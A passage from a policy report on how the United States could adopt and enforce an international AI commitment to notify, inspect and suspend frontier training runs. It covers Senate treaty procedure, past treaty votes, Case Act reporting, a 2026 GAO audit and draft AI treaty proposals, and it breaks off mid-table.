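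Suspension gets the most demanding rule because it would cost companies the most. Congress would vote when the governments signed the text, so the duty and the power to enforce it would already be law when a company crossed the threshold, and officials could act within hours. If Congress voted only once the threshold was crossed, the company and its allies in Congress would have a chance to block the suspension just when the other government was relying on it.

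The Iran dispute suggests that the act should expressly cover promises to negotiate if the United States promises anything in return, and that any waiting period should run from the day of signature, whether or not the president submits the text. Congress could also require the administration to send it any legal opinion that an agreement falls outside the act, though a president might claim that the advice is confidential.

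A waiting period could also wreck urgent diplomacy on AI. If the United States and another government agreed to halt their largest training runs immediately, the other government might refuse to wait 60 days for Congress. The 2015 act dealt with a similar problem by exempting sanctions relief that was already under way during the talks. An AI act could allow a single temporary halt of, say, 60 days while Congress considered the agreement. Companies would object to this emergency power, and Congress would need to set a high threshold for using it.

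Such an act can require only so much of a president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department maintains that Congress cannot dictate the "time, scope, or objectives" of international negotiations. One federal appeals court agreed, in a case about a law that ordered the secretary of state to negotiate a convention on sea turtles. Congress still passes such laws, and presidents sometimes sign them while announcing that they will treat the order as optional. Congress can more safely offer an incentive, by promising a fast vote to a president who pursues its objectives and leaving a president with other aims to use the ordinary procedures.

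Either house could withdraw the promise of a fast vote by changing its own rules. The act itself would also have to pass first, which would probably take 60 votes in the Senate. That is fewer than the 67 needed for a treaty but more than either party usually holds.

### Bills before Congress

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented on 23 September 2026 goes much further than the AI commitment on domestic regulation. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

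A domestic law like this could support an international agreement even without a clause on diplomacy. A department that could inspect companies and stop prohibited work would have most of the powers needed for duties (b) and (c). The president could then promise another government to use those powers in agreed circumstances, with a stronger legal basis than today's general science statutes provide. Foreign inspectors would still need their own legal right of entry.

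A conditional power would fit the AI commitment better than a permanent ban, because the commitment limits training runs only after its trigger. If the law banned superintelligence but gave officials no power to stop large training runs that fell short of it, the president could not keep the promise in duty (c).

Sanders's bill and Markey's Saudi bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the new Congress.

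## Taking a treaty through the Senate

A bill lapses when a Congress ends, but a treaty stays with the Senate until senators approve it, dispose of it or send it back to the president. If the president submitted the AI commitment as a treaty, senators could therefore leave it pending for decades.

### From signature to ratification

A treaty goes through six main steps:

1. An American official signs the finished text. For most modern treaties, a signature does not yet bind the United States.
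2. The president sends the text to the Senate, usually with the State Department's explanation of each article.
3. The Foreign Relations Committee considers the treaty and decides whether to report it to the full Senate.
4. Senators debate it and vote on any terms they want to attach.
5. The Senate votes on the resolution of ratification, which needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting.
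6. The president ratifies the treaty, and the United States exchanges documents with the other government or deposits one with the treaty's official keeper.

The committee can recommend approval or rejection, make no recommendation, or take no action. If it reports a treaty and the full Senate doesn't finish considering it before the Congress ends, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again.

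The majority leader can bring a particular treaty to the floor with a motion that senators cannot debate. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators can debate the treaty itself under the Senate's normal rules, so ending debate may take 60 votes, as it does for a bill. If 67 senators support the treaty, they have enough votes to end debate, but the majority leader may prefer to use the time for bills or nominations.

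Only the final vote on a treaty, or a vote to postpone it indefinitely, needs a two-thirds majority. A simple majority can amend the text or add terms to the resolution, so 51 senators could rewrite the AI commitment without having enough votes to approve it.

Mulligan describes the main kinds of terms, though the Senate has not always used the labels consistently:

- A reservation limits or changes what the United States owes, and the other party must accept it.
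- An understanding explains how the United States reads a provision, without changing it.
- A declaration gives the Senate's position on a related issue.
- A condition or proviso often sets a procedure, such as requiring the president to certify something before ratifying.

The president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting the conditions the Senate attaches to its consent. If senators amend the text itself, the other government must agree to the change. In 1795, for example, the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified the treaty without objecting.

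### Where treaties stop

The Senate rarely votes a treaty down. More often, a treaty stalls because the Foreign Relations Committee does not report it or the majority leader does not schedule a vote. The oldest entry in the U.S. Senate's 2006 list, *Treaties*, is a labour convention on the right to organise that reached the Senate in August 1949 and that the United States has still not ratified. President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention to the Senate in 1994, and the committee endorsed it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

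Even a treaty with little opposition can take years. The Senate received a tax treaty with Chile in 2012 and approved it in June 2023 by 95 votes to 2. Senator Rand Paul had long objected to the financial information that such treaties let governments share, and his objections prevented a quick vote.

The process can also be fast. The protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO reached the Senate on 11 July 2022, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaty Documents Received in the Senate During the Current Congress*. The Senate approved them 23 days later, on 3 August. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and both parties' leaders wanted a quick vote.

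The Senate has done very little with treaties since then. In August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* listed only one treaty received during the 2025–2026 Congress, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases. It was dated 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump took office, and the committee listed no later action on any treaty. By August, the Senate therefore appeared to have approved no treaties in that Congress, and Trump appeared to have sent it none in his second term. A few dozen older treaties were still pending.

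### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States has signed one binding agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union.

Governments that join the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government can apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks another way. The convention does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security.

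Neither Biden nor Trump appears to have sent the convention to the Senate, so senators have had no opportunity to reject it. It was not among the most recent treaties on the committee's list in August 2026, almost two years after the signature. Biden had only four months left in office when his administration signed it, and Trump has opposed new AI regulation.

The signature still has a small legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This does not oblige the United States to carry out the detailed rules of the convention it signed. Joining that convention would do little for the AI commitment, because it sets no limits on training runs.

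### Five treaty votes compared

Five votes since 1997 show how treaties succeed or fail in the full Senate. Democratic presidents sought approval in all five cases, so the number of Republican votes decided each result.

| Treaty | Vote | Votes needed | Republicans in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29 of 55 | Approved |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, October 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | 4 of 54 | Rejected |
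| New START, December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 of 42 | Approved |
| Disabilities Convention, December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 8 of 47 | Rejected |
| Kigali Amendment, September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 21 of 50 | Approved |

#### Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, which makes it the closest of the five to the AI commitment. President George H. W. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993. Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and senior military officers supported the convention. The main chemical industry association also supported it, because countries that joined would restrict trade in certain chemicals with those that did not.

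The Clinton administration asked the Senate to cancel a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention planned for September 1996, after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against it. The following spring, the two sides agreed on 28 conditions. Senators removed five others that supporters considered fatal, including one that would have delayed ratification until Russia had ratified. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, announced his support on the day of the vote, after Clinton promised in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw if other countries used the convention to spread chemical weapons technology. The convention entered into force five days later. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no say in the convention's governing body.

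#### Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. Democrats demanded a vote. Majority Leader Trent Lott unexpectedly offered one at less than two weeks' notice, and they accepted before they had secured enough support.

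The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the nuclear test ban treaty, but six former defence secretaries opposed it. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories could not guarantee that computer simulations would keep the arsenal reliable without tests, and senators doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions. When defeat looked certain, 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, but a few Republicans insisted on holding it.

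#### New START

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. President Obama sent it to the Senate on 13 May 2010, and the committee reported it on 1 October with 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*.

Military leaders strongly supported New START. An earlier treaty had expired in December 2009, so American inspectors could no longer visit Russian nuclear bases and would return only if the new treaty entered into force. Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had bargained hardest for the money, still opposed the treaty, but the promise made it easier for others in his party to vote yes.

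#### Disabilities Convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities was largely modelled on American law, and its supporters said that joining would require no new legislation. The US Chamber of Commerce and veterans' groups backed it. Dole, by then 89 and in a wheelchair, came to the Senate floor to show his support.

Opponents, led by home-schooling groups, warned that a UN committee might interfere with how parents educated their children. The convention's supporters pointed out that the committee could only make recommendations. Many Republicans also objected to voting on any treaty between an election and the start of the new Congress, though the Senate had approved New START during such a period two years earlier. The convention fell five votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

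#### Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires countries to reduce their use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. In December 2020, Congress had already ordered an 85 percent cut. Manufacturers of air conditioners and refrigerators wanted the United States to join because they sold the replacement technology abroad and the amendment would restrict trade with non-members from 2033. Senators also voted unanimously for a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country under the protocol, which gave Republicans a reason to vote yes that was unrelated to climate policy.

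### What the approved treaties had in common

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kigali Amendment. Industry supported both, and domestic law already required much of what they demanded. These advantages do not guarantee approval, since the Disabilities Convention had them too and the Senate did not approve it. Nor does military backing, since the Senate rejected the test ban treaty even though the Joint Chiefs supported it.

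What the United States would lose by staying out seems to explain the results better. Chemical companies and refrigerator makers stood to lose trade, and the armed forces had already lost their inspections in Russia. By contrast, the country lost little by rejecting the Disabilities Convention, and the test ban could not enter into force until 44 named countries had ratified it, some of which had not even signed. Five cases cannot prove that these losses decided the results, and poor timing might have defeated the test ban anyway. But a president who wanted approval for an AI treaty would do well to show what the country would lose by refusing.

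The AI commitment has such an argument in its favour, because the United States could have the other country's AI companies inspected only if it accepted inspections at home. Its other advantages are only partial. In September 2026, technology executives urged the United Nations to act on AI, as Barrett reported, and three American AI companies later signed the Paris Call. Neither step amounts to support for a duty to stop their own training runs. Congress has also not passed an AI equivalent of the 2020 cut in refrigerants, although it could pass one before the president submitted the treaty.

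### Counting votes for an AI treaty

Senators cannot vote on a treaty until the president sends it to them, and Trump has shown little interest in binding AI rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he opposed new regulation as Congress struggled to agree on a law. At his later summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

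The summit did produce something similar to duty (a). The two presidents agreed to create an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Mills reported that their governments would discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. Trump has also been willing to make agreements with rivals on other dangers. After he met Xi and President Vladimir Putin in China in November, the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

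#### Democrats

On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on AI. They wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen led the group and that they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. The senators cited American-Soviet nuclear agreements as evidence that rivals can negotiate limits and check compliance.

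Van Hollen's group called for verification, one of the main elements of the AI commitment, but asked Trump only to consider another, a halt to development. The formal agreement they sought also need not be a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, went further, calling for a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Including him, 18 senators had publicly supported some kind of AI agreement with China.

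That leaves most Democrats uncommitted. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the new majority and control the Senate's schedule, was then pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips. A senator can want both chip controls and an agreement, but strict controls might make China less willing to sign.

#### Republicans

No Republican signed Van Hollen's letter. The party's most prominent supporter of AI regulation is probably Josh Hawley, who has worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on an AI bill. The two pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Hawley also wants to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, a position that Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

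Senators who support domestic rules may not support a treaty. Hawley was the only senator to vote against admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO. He and Jim Risch, the Foreign Relations Committee's chairman, are among the 24 Republican sponsors (BillTrack50, 2026) of a bill that would require the Senate's consent before the United States joins or rejoins any climate agreement (AIP, *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*, 2026). These senators might also insist on a two-thirds vote for an AI agreement they wanted to stop.

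Competition with China is another obstacle. At a hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Opponents of the AI commitment would argue that a suspension gives up that lead. Supporters would have to show that China would stop too and that inspectors could confirm it.

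#### The Senate elected in November 2026

Democrats and the independents who vote with them hold 47 seats until 3 January 2027 and will hold 56 after that. To reach 67 votes, they would need 20 of the 53 Republicans in the old Senate but only 11 of the 44 in the new one. A few Democrats might vote no, and supporters would need one more Republican for each Democrat who did.

In a Senate with 44 Republicans, an AI treaty supported by all 56 other senators would need 11 Republican votes, or 25 percent of the Republicans. In the five earlier votes, the share of Republicans in favour ranged from about 7 percent for the test ban to 53 percent for the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Republicans supported an AI treaty at the same rate as New START, about 14 would vote for it, and it would pass with 70 votes. If they supported it at the same rate as the Disabilities Convention, only seven or eight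 would vote for it, and it would fail by three or four votes.

These rates may overstate the support available now. Democrats won nine Republican seats in November, including that of Susan Collins of Maine, who had voted for both New START and the Disabilities Convention. The remaining Republicans are likely to be more sceptical of treaties on average.

A treaty from Trump might do much better because Republican senators would be voting on their own president's agreement. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and George W. Bush's treaty on nuclear warheads by 95 to 0 in 2003. Democrats who supported limits on AI would have little reason to oppose a Trump treaty that contained them. The 67 votes therefore look attainable if Trump wants a treaty, but there is no sign that he does.

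The new Senate also narrows the gap between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement. Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill (Stevenson 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). If every Democrat supported the agreement, a treaty would need seven more Republican votes than a bill. Since duties (b) and (c) would probably need legislation in any case, the president would have to win both the treaty vote and the vote on legislation to put a treaty into practice.

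If Trump opposed the whole idea, Democrats could try to pass domestic AI rules over his veto. Stevenson calculates that an override would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Even then, Congress could not make the president sign an agreement with another country.

### Conditions on a duty that begins later

Senators who accept a conditional duty may still want to decide for themselves whether the emergency has begun. They could add a condition that requires another vote when AI systems do more than the agreed share of a company's research.

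The Senate considered a similar idea after the First World War. Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant obliged members to protect each other from outside aggression. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed a reservation under which the United States would have no such obligation unless Congress approved it "in any particular case". President Wilson thought this would destroy the promise and told Democrats to reject the treaty with Lodge's reservations. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor of that version, seven votes short of two-thirds, and the United States never joined the League.

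The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 gives its members some of this freedom. Each ally must help another that comes under attack, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary". The Senate approved the treaty 82 to 13. Allied governments accepted the looser wording partly because American troops and shared military plans gave them other reasons to believe the United States would act. Other governments would have no such evidence that the United States would keep a vague promise to suspend AI training.

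#### What another vote would do

The effect of a second vote on the AI commitment would depend on who voted and what happened if they did nothing. If two-thirds of the Senate had to approve the suspension again, 34 senators could prevent it. If both houses had to pass a law, a majority in either could stop it, as could 41 senators who refused to end debate. In both cases, the company could continue training if lawmakers did nothing.

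The delay could be just as damaging. The Senate took 23 days to approve even the 2022 NATO protocols, which almost every senator supported. In that time, a company might finish a training run or move it to another country.

The effect of the second vote would also depend on its legal form. If senators wrote it as a reservation and the other government accepted it, the United States could refuse to suspend training without breaking the treaty. The other government would probably demand the same freedom, and duty (c) would become a promise to consider suspension. If senators wrote it only as a domestic instruction to the president, the international duty would stay in force, so a vote against suspension would put the United States in breach.

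The case for a second vote is respectable. Senators who approved the treaty in 2027 might know little about what AI systems could do in 2030, and voters might reasonably expect their representatives to decide on a measure that could cost companies billions of dollars. Requiring a second vote might also attract the last few Republicans the treaty needed. But the other government would accept duties in return for an American promise that 34 senators could cancel.

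Negotiators could limit the damage by making suspension start automatically and last, say, 60 days, after which training could resume unless Congress voted to extend the halt. Putting this in the treaty itself would give both governments the same right. Negotiators could also forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. Senators could still insist on changing the text, but they would have to reopen the negotiation openly.

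#### Conditions that could help

Other conditions could make the commitment stronger. The U.S. Senate's *TreatyRes. 6 for TreatyDoc. 117* (2022) required the president to make certain certifications to the Senate before ratifying the NATO protocols, and tied American support for any later NATO member to consultation with the Senate. For an AI treaty, senators could require the president to certify that American experts could detect a large secret training run in the other country. This would delay ratification if the experts could not, but it would reduce the risk that only American companies would stop.

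The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for duty (b). One of the Senate's 28 conditions for ratifying it required the government to obtain a search warrant when the owner of a plant refused to admit inspectors. Another barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. An AI treaty could have similar rules on warrants and on copying a company's model or code. These would protect companies and make a court challenge less likely to succeed, but strict rules could weaken inspections, especially if the other government adopted the same ones.

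Senators could also bar ratification until Congress passes the law needed for inspections and suspension. They set no such condition for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in April 1997. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants did not begin until 2000. A similar gap would leave duty (c) in force but unenforceable against companies. Requiring the law first would avoid this, but opponents who could not defeat the treaty could then try to stop ratification by blocking the law.

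An understanding could settle how the United States would measure the share of research done by AI systems, but it would help only if the other government agreed to use the same method. If senators chose a method under which almost no company could ever exceed the threshold, duty (c) would remain in the treaty but almost never apply. Senators could also require a new Senate vote for every technical change to the method or the compute limit, whereas governments can adjust some of the Montreal Protocol's limits without a new ratification.

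## Reporting the commitment to Congress and the public

Senators can read a treaty before it binds the United States. If the president instead makes an AI commitment as a sole executive agreement or a political commitment, members of Congress may see it only after officials have signed it, and they depend on the Case Act to get the text.

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after a congressional subcommittee discovered that the executive branch had made agreements on military aid and bases without Congress's knowledge. The original law required the State Department to send Congress each binding agreement within 60 days of its entry into force, which could come months or years after signature. Officials read the law as not covering political commitments. Congress addressed both problems in amendments that took effect in September 2023. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning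 Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024) describes the changes as the most sweeping transparency reforms in this field in fifty years.

### The timetable

The Act now covers both binding agreements and qualifying non-binding instruments. Officials have to meet these deadlines:

1. Within 15 days of concluding a text, the agency responsible sends it to the State Department and identifies the legal authority for it.
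2. By the end of the month after signature, the State Department sends Congress the text and a detailed description of that authority.
3. By the end of the month after the text takes effect, the department reports it again, with any changes and a statement of any new law or regulation needed to carry it out.
4. Within 120 days of the text taking effect, the department publishes it on its website, along with the legal authority.

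If officials signed the AI commitment on 10 January 2027 and it took effect that day, the State Department would have to receive the text by 25 January, Congress by 28 February and the public by 10 May. A company could cross the agreed threshold, and the United States could notify the other government, before any member of Congress had seen the text.

Officials must also give Congress any annexes, side letters and implementing arrangements made around the same time as the main text. A side letter naming the covered companies would go to Congress with the main text. If the governments add an implementing document later, the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of either foreign affairs committee can request it, and the department normally has 30 days to provide it.

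Some texts go to Congress but not to the public. The exemptions from publication cover classified information, anything that other laws protect from disclosure, military operations, and the technical details of projects carried out under an already published text. They apply to any text that "contains" protected information, so one annex with a company's trade secrets might keep the whole AI commitment unpublished.

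### When a political commitment must be reported

The Act applies to a non-binding text only if two conditions are met. First, the other participant must be a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity, which can include a company. Second, either the text "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of one of the two committees has written to the secretary of state about it.

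The State Department's rule, *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (Federal Register, 2023), lists seven factors for judging significance. No single factor is decisive.

| Factor | The AI commitment as a political commitment |
|---|---|
| Importance to relations with another country, such as through a new policy | Strong, since it would start a new policy on a sensitive technology |
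| Effect on the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States | Weak for notification, stronger for inspection and suspension |
| Effect on state laws | Small, apart from possible conflicts with trade-secret laws |
| Effect on the budget | Modest, mainly the cost of inspectors |
| Changes to US law needed to keep the promise | Strong for inspection and suspension |
| New commitment or risk for the whole nation | Strong for suspension |
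| Interest from Congress or the public | Strong, since 18 senators have already supported some kind of AI agreement with China |

The AI commitment would almost certainly qualify, but many of the AI texts that governments sign might not. Under the rule, the department usually won't submit texts from the regular work of bodies such as the United Nations and the G20 if they become public within 30 days. It treats the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials the same way. The Manchester Compact could fall into the first group if the G20 adopts it, and a joint statement after a summit could fall into the second. Members of Congress could still read these texts, but they would not receive a statement of the legal authority or any new law needed.

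The agency or State Department bureau that negotiated a text is the first to judge its significance. Members of Congress, including those in the minority party, can check that judgment by making a written request. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador would detain people removed from the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report.

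### What the 2026 audit found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its first required audit of the new system in June 2026. The audit covered 311 texts that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis (2026) reports in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that 88 of these were non-binding.

The department reported 90 of the 311 late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. In one case, officials concluded an agreement on 4 November 2024, and Congress did not receive it until the end of March 2025. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time.

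| | Binding agreements | Non-binding texts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Published by July 2025 | 77% | 100% | 86% |
| Published within 120 days | 38% | 78% | 53% |

The publication figures, estimated from a sample of 156 texts, suggest that the public would be more likely to see the AI commitment on time if it were non-binding. One reason may be that agencies must send signed originals or certified copies of binding agreements but only the text of non-binding ones.

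The true record could be worse than these figures, because the auditors looked only at texts that agencies had submitted. The State Department emails more than 100 agencies each month to ask for non-binding texts, but agencies need to reply only if they have one, so the department cannot tell whether an agency that doesn't answer had nothing to report or forgot. Congress had also ordered the department to set up a way for its staff to report suspected breaches of the Act, but the department had not done so by May 2026.

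Published texts are also hard to find. The State Department spreads agreements, non-binding texts and the legal authority for each across four webpages, and readers can't search all of them by country or subject. A researcher looking for US commitments on AI would have to open the monthly files one by one.

The State Department accepted five of the seven recommendations. It agreed to track late submissions, ask agencies for the legal authority behind non-binding texts, give staff a way to report breaches, and improve the website. It refused to ask agencies to confirm periodically that they had submitted everything, calling this unreasonable. It also said it already had written procedures for publication. The auditors replied that the department's regulations set a deadline but do not explain how staff should meet it.

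Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, agrees with the auditors. He argues that officials advance their careers by negotiating agreements but gain little from reporting them. Confirmation from agencies would be especially useful for non-binding AI texts, because the department may not know they exist.

### The standard statement of legal authority

The Act requires a "detailed description" of the legal authority for each text, and an explanation if officials rely on Article II. For non-binding texts, the State Department has so far used the same sentence every time, asserting that the president has authority "to represent the nation in foreign affairs", including by communicating with foreign governments and choosing the form of diplomacy. The department used it for the Islamabad Memorandum with Iran, for arrangements to send migrants to third countries, and for the Political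 Understanding on military AI.

The sentence may be adequate authority for making a non-binding promise, but Congress could not learn from it how the government would keep that promise. For the AI commitment, members would want to know which law allows officials to find out what share of a company's research its AI systems perform.

A second standard statement could mislead them more. GAO found that the department routinely told Congress it expected to need no new law or regulation to carry out the texts it reported. That statement would probably be wrong for the AI commitment if the government meant to carry out inspections and suspension. The department might reply that a political commitment never requires legislation, because the United States is legally free not to keep it. Molly Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, a commentary for the libertarian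 Cato Institute, also finds it unclear how a non-binding text could "require" a new statute. If the department took that view, its report to Congress would leave out the AI commitment's main practical weakness, which is that the government probably couldn't carry it out without new law or regulation.

### Texts that can escape the Act

The largest gap concerns defence and intelligence. The Act exempts a non-binding text if officials sign it, bring it into operation or implement it under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency relies on. A committee chair's written request does not override the exemption. Molly Nixon reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway.

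The exemption depends on the legal authority that officials use, not on the subject. The State Department reported the Political Understanding, for example, even though it concerns armed forces. If the State Department signed the AI commitment, it would probably have to report that too. But if an intelligence agency monitored foreign data centres to check compliance, or the Pentagon exchanged the warnings, officials could argue that they were implementing the commitment under exempt authority.

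One argument for the exemption is that it spares the armed forces from reporting thousands of routine arrangements, some of which might reveal how they operate. But secrecy alone does not justify it, because the Act already lets the State Department give Congress classified material separately. The exemption does not cover binding agreements, which must go to Congress even if a military agency concludes them. A president who wanted to keep an AI understanding from Congress would therefore have a reason to make it non-binding.

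The other gap is that officials must write down the substance of an oral international agreement, but the Act has no clear equivalent for an oral political commitment. The Congressional Research Service thinks the definition of a qualifying non-binding instrument could arguably include an oral commitment, but that a court might infer the opposite because Congress expressly required a written version only for binding agreements. State Department officials told the auditors that US agencies do not make oral international agreements. That assurance does not cover political commitments, and Vance described some of the understandings with Iran as oral.

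Suppose two presidents agreed in conversation to warn each other when AI systems did more than half of a company's AI research. Officials might have no duty to record the commitment, and a later administration might not know whether the presidents had meant half the working hours or half the results. Congress could fix this by extending the writing requirement to political commitments.

### The Lawfare lawsuit

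The audit covered reports only up to March 2025. Hollis thinks compliance has worsened since then. The Lawfare Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the site he was writing for, sued the State Department over the issue on 6 March 2026.

Anderson (2026) gives Lawfare's account in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*. By July 2025, the State Department had published the texts of 20 binding agreements that year, only seven of them signed under the new administration. It then stopped abruptly, the same month it laid off many employees, and later resumed only occasionally. When Lawfare sued, the department had published no binding agreement that had entered into force since June 2025. The missing texts allegedly included deportation arrangements with Costa Rica and Panama and a minerals deal with Ukraine. CREW, the watchdog group representing Lawfare, also lists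 routine agreements, such as one on American space launches in Sweden.

The State Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Lawfare had suffered no injury entitling it to sue and that other agencies might be holding the texts. On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg rejected most of these arguments. In his opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026), he reasoned that a law requiring publication gives the public a right to the information, so withholding it can be an injury in itself. He called the Case Act "a quintessential public-disclosure law". The department had also blamed its staff cuts, and he answered that "every agency must juggle resource constraints".

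Boasberg dismissed Lawfare's claim that the department had made a general decision to stop complying with the Act, because Lawfare had not offered enough facts to show that such a decision existed. He has not yet decided whether the department broke the law, and at this stage he had to assume that Lawfare's allegations were true. Some other courts also require proof that missing information caused further harm, though Boasberg thought Lawfare could meet that test as well.

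Anderson wrote on 8 September that Lawfare would now argue the merits, and asked readers to report other missing texts. By 22 September the department had partly caught up, having published statements of legal authority for months up to July 2026.

If other courts agree with Boasberg, a news organisation could sue to see the AI commitment once the publication deadline had passed. That would be an advance, because courts usually dismiss challenges to a president's foreign policy. But the right to sue covers only texts that the Act requires the department to publish, and no one could use it to make the government notify, inspect or suspend.

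### Why reporting is not consent

A report gives members of Congress the chance to hold hearings, question officials or pass a law against an agreement. Since 2023, a report may also reach them before a signed agreement enters into force, while they can still try to stop it. Molly Nixon objects that "transparency is not the same as consent", and the Act's design supports her, because it does not require Congress to vote on a text it receives or the president to wait for Congress's reaction. Under the State Department's rule, even failing to follow the reporting procedures does not affect an agreement's legal validity.

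If Congress received AI agreements for years without objecting, a president's lawyers might still cite Dames & Moore to argue that it had accepted the president's power to make them. The argument would be weak if the reports arrived late or explained little, but its possible use gives members who disagree a reason to object in writing.

Congress has sometimes withheld money to enforce reporting. For 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007, it barred spending to carry out agreements that the department had not reported on time. The bar ended as soon as the department sent the text, so the penalty for delay was small. Molly Nixon proposes an automatic restriction on funds for any agreement reported late, lasting until Congress votes to lift it. Such a rule could stop inspections under the AI commitment, because the government would have to pay inspectors, but it would have much less effect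 on notification, which costs almost nothing.

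## Writing a trigger and making it enforceable against companies

To write the AI commitment's trigger, negotiators would have to choose what share of AI research activates the three duties, how to measure that share, and who decides when a company has reached it. The United States would also need domestic law to make companies comply.

### Three proposals for AI agreements

The proposal closest to the AI commitment is the "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. A company could still train a model above the threshold, but the institutes would test the model during development, and auditors would examine the company's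 security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the company pause.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, drafted a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP without waiting for a trigger. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. A technical body could order a pause if its monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. Its director could also change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with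 a veto.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute limit and asks when governments should relax it. He therefore designs a trigger for ending a duty, a subject the other two proposals cover only briefly.

| | Conditional treaty | Superintelligence agreement | Finke's exit design |
|---|---|---|---|
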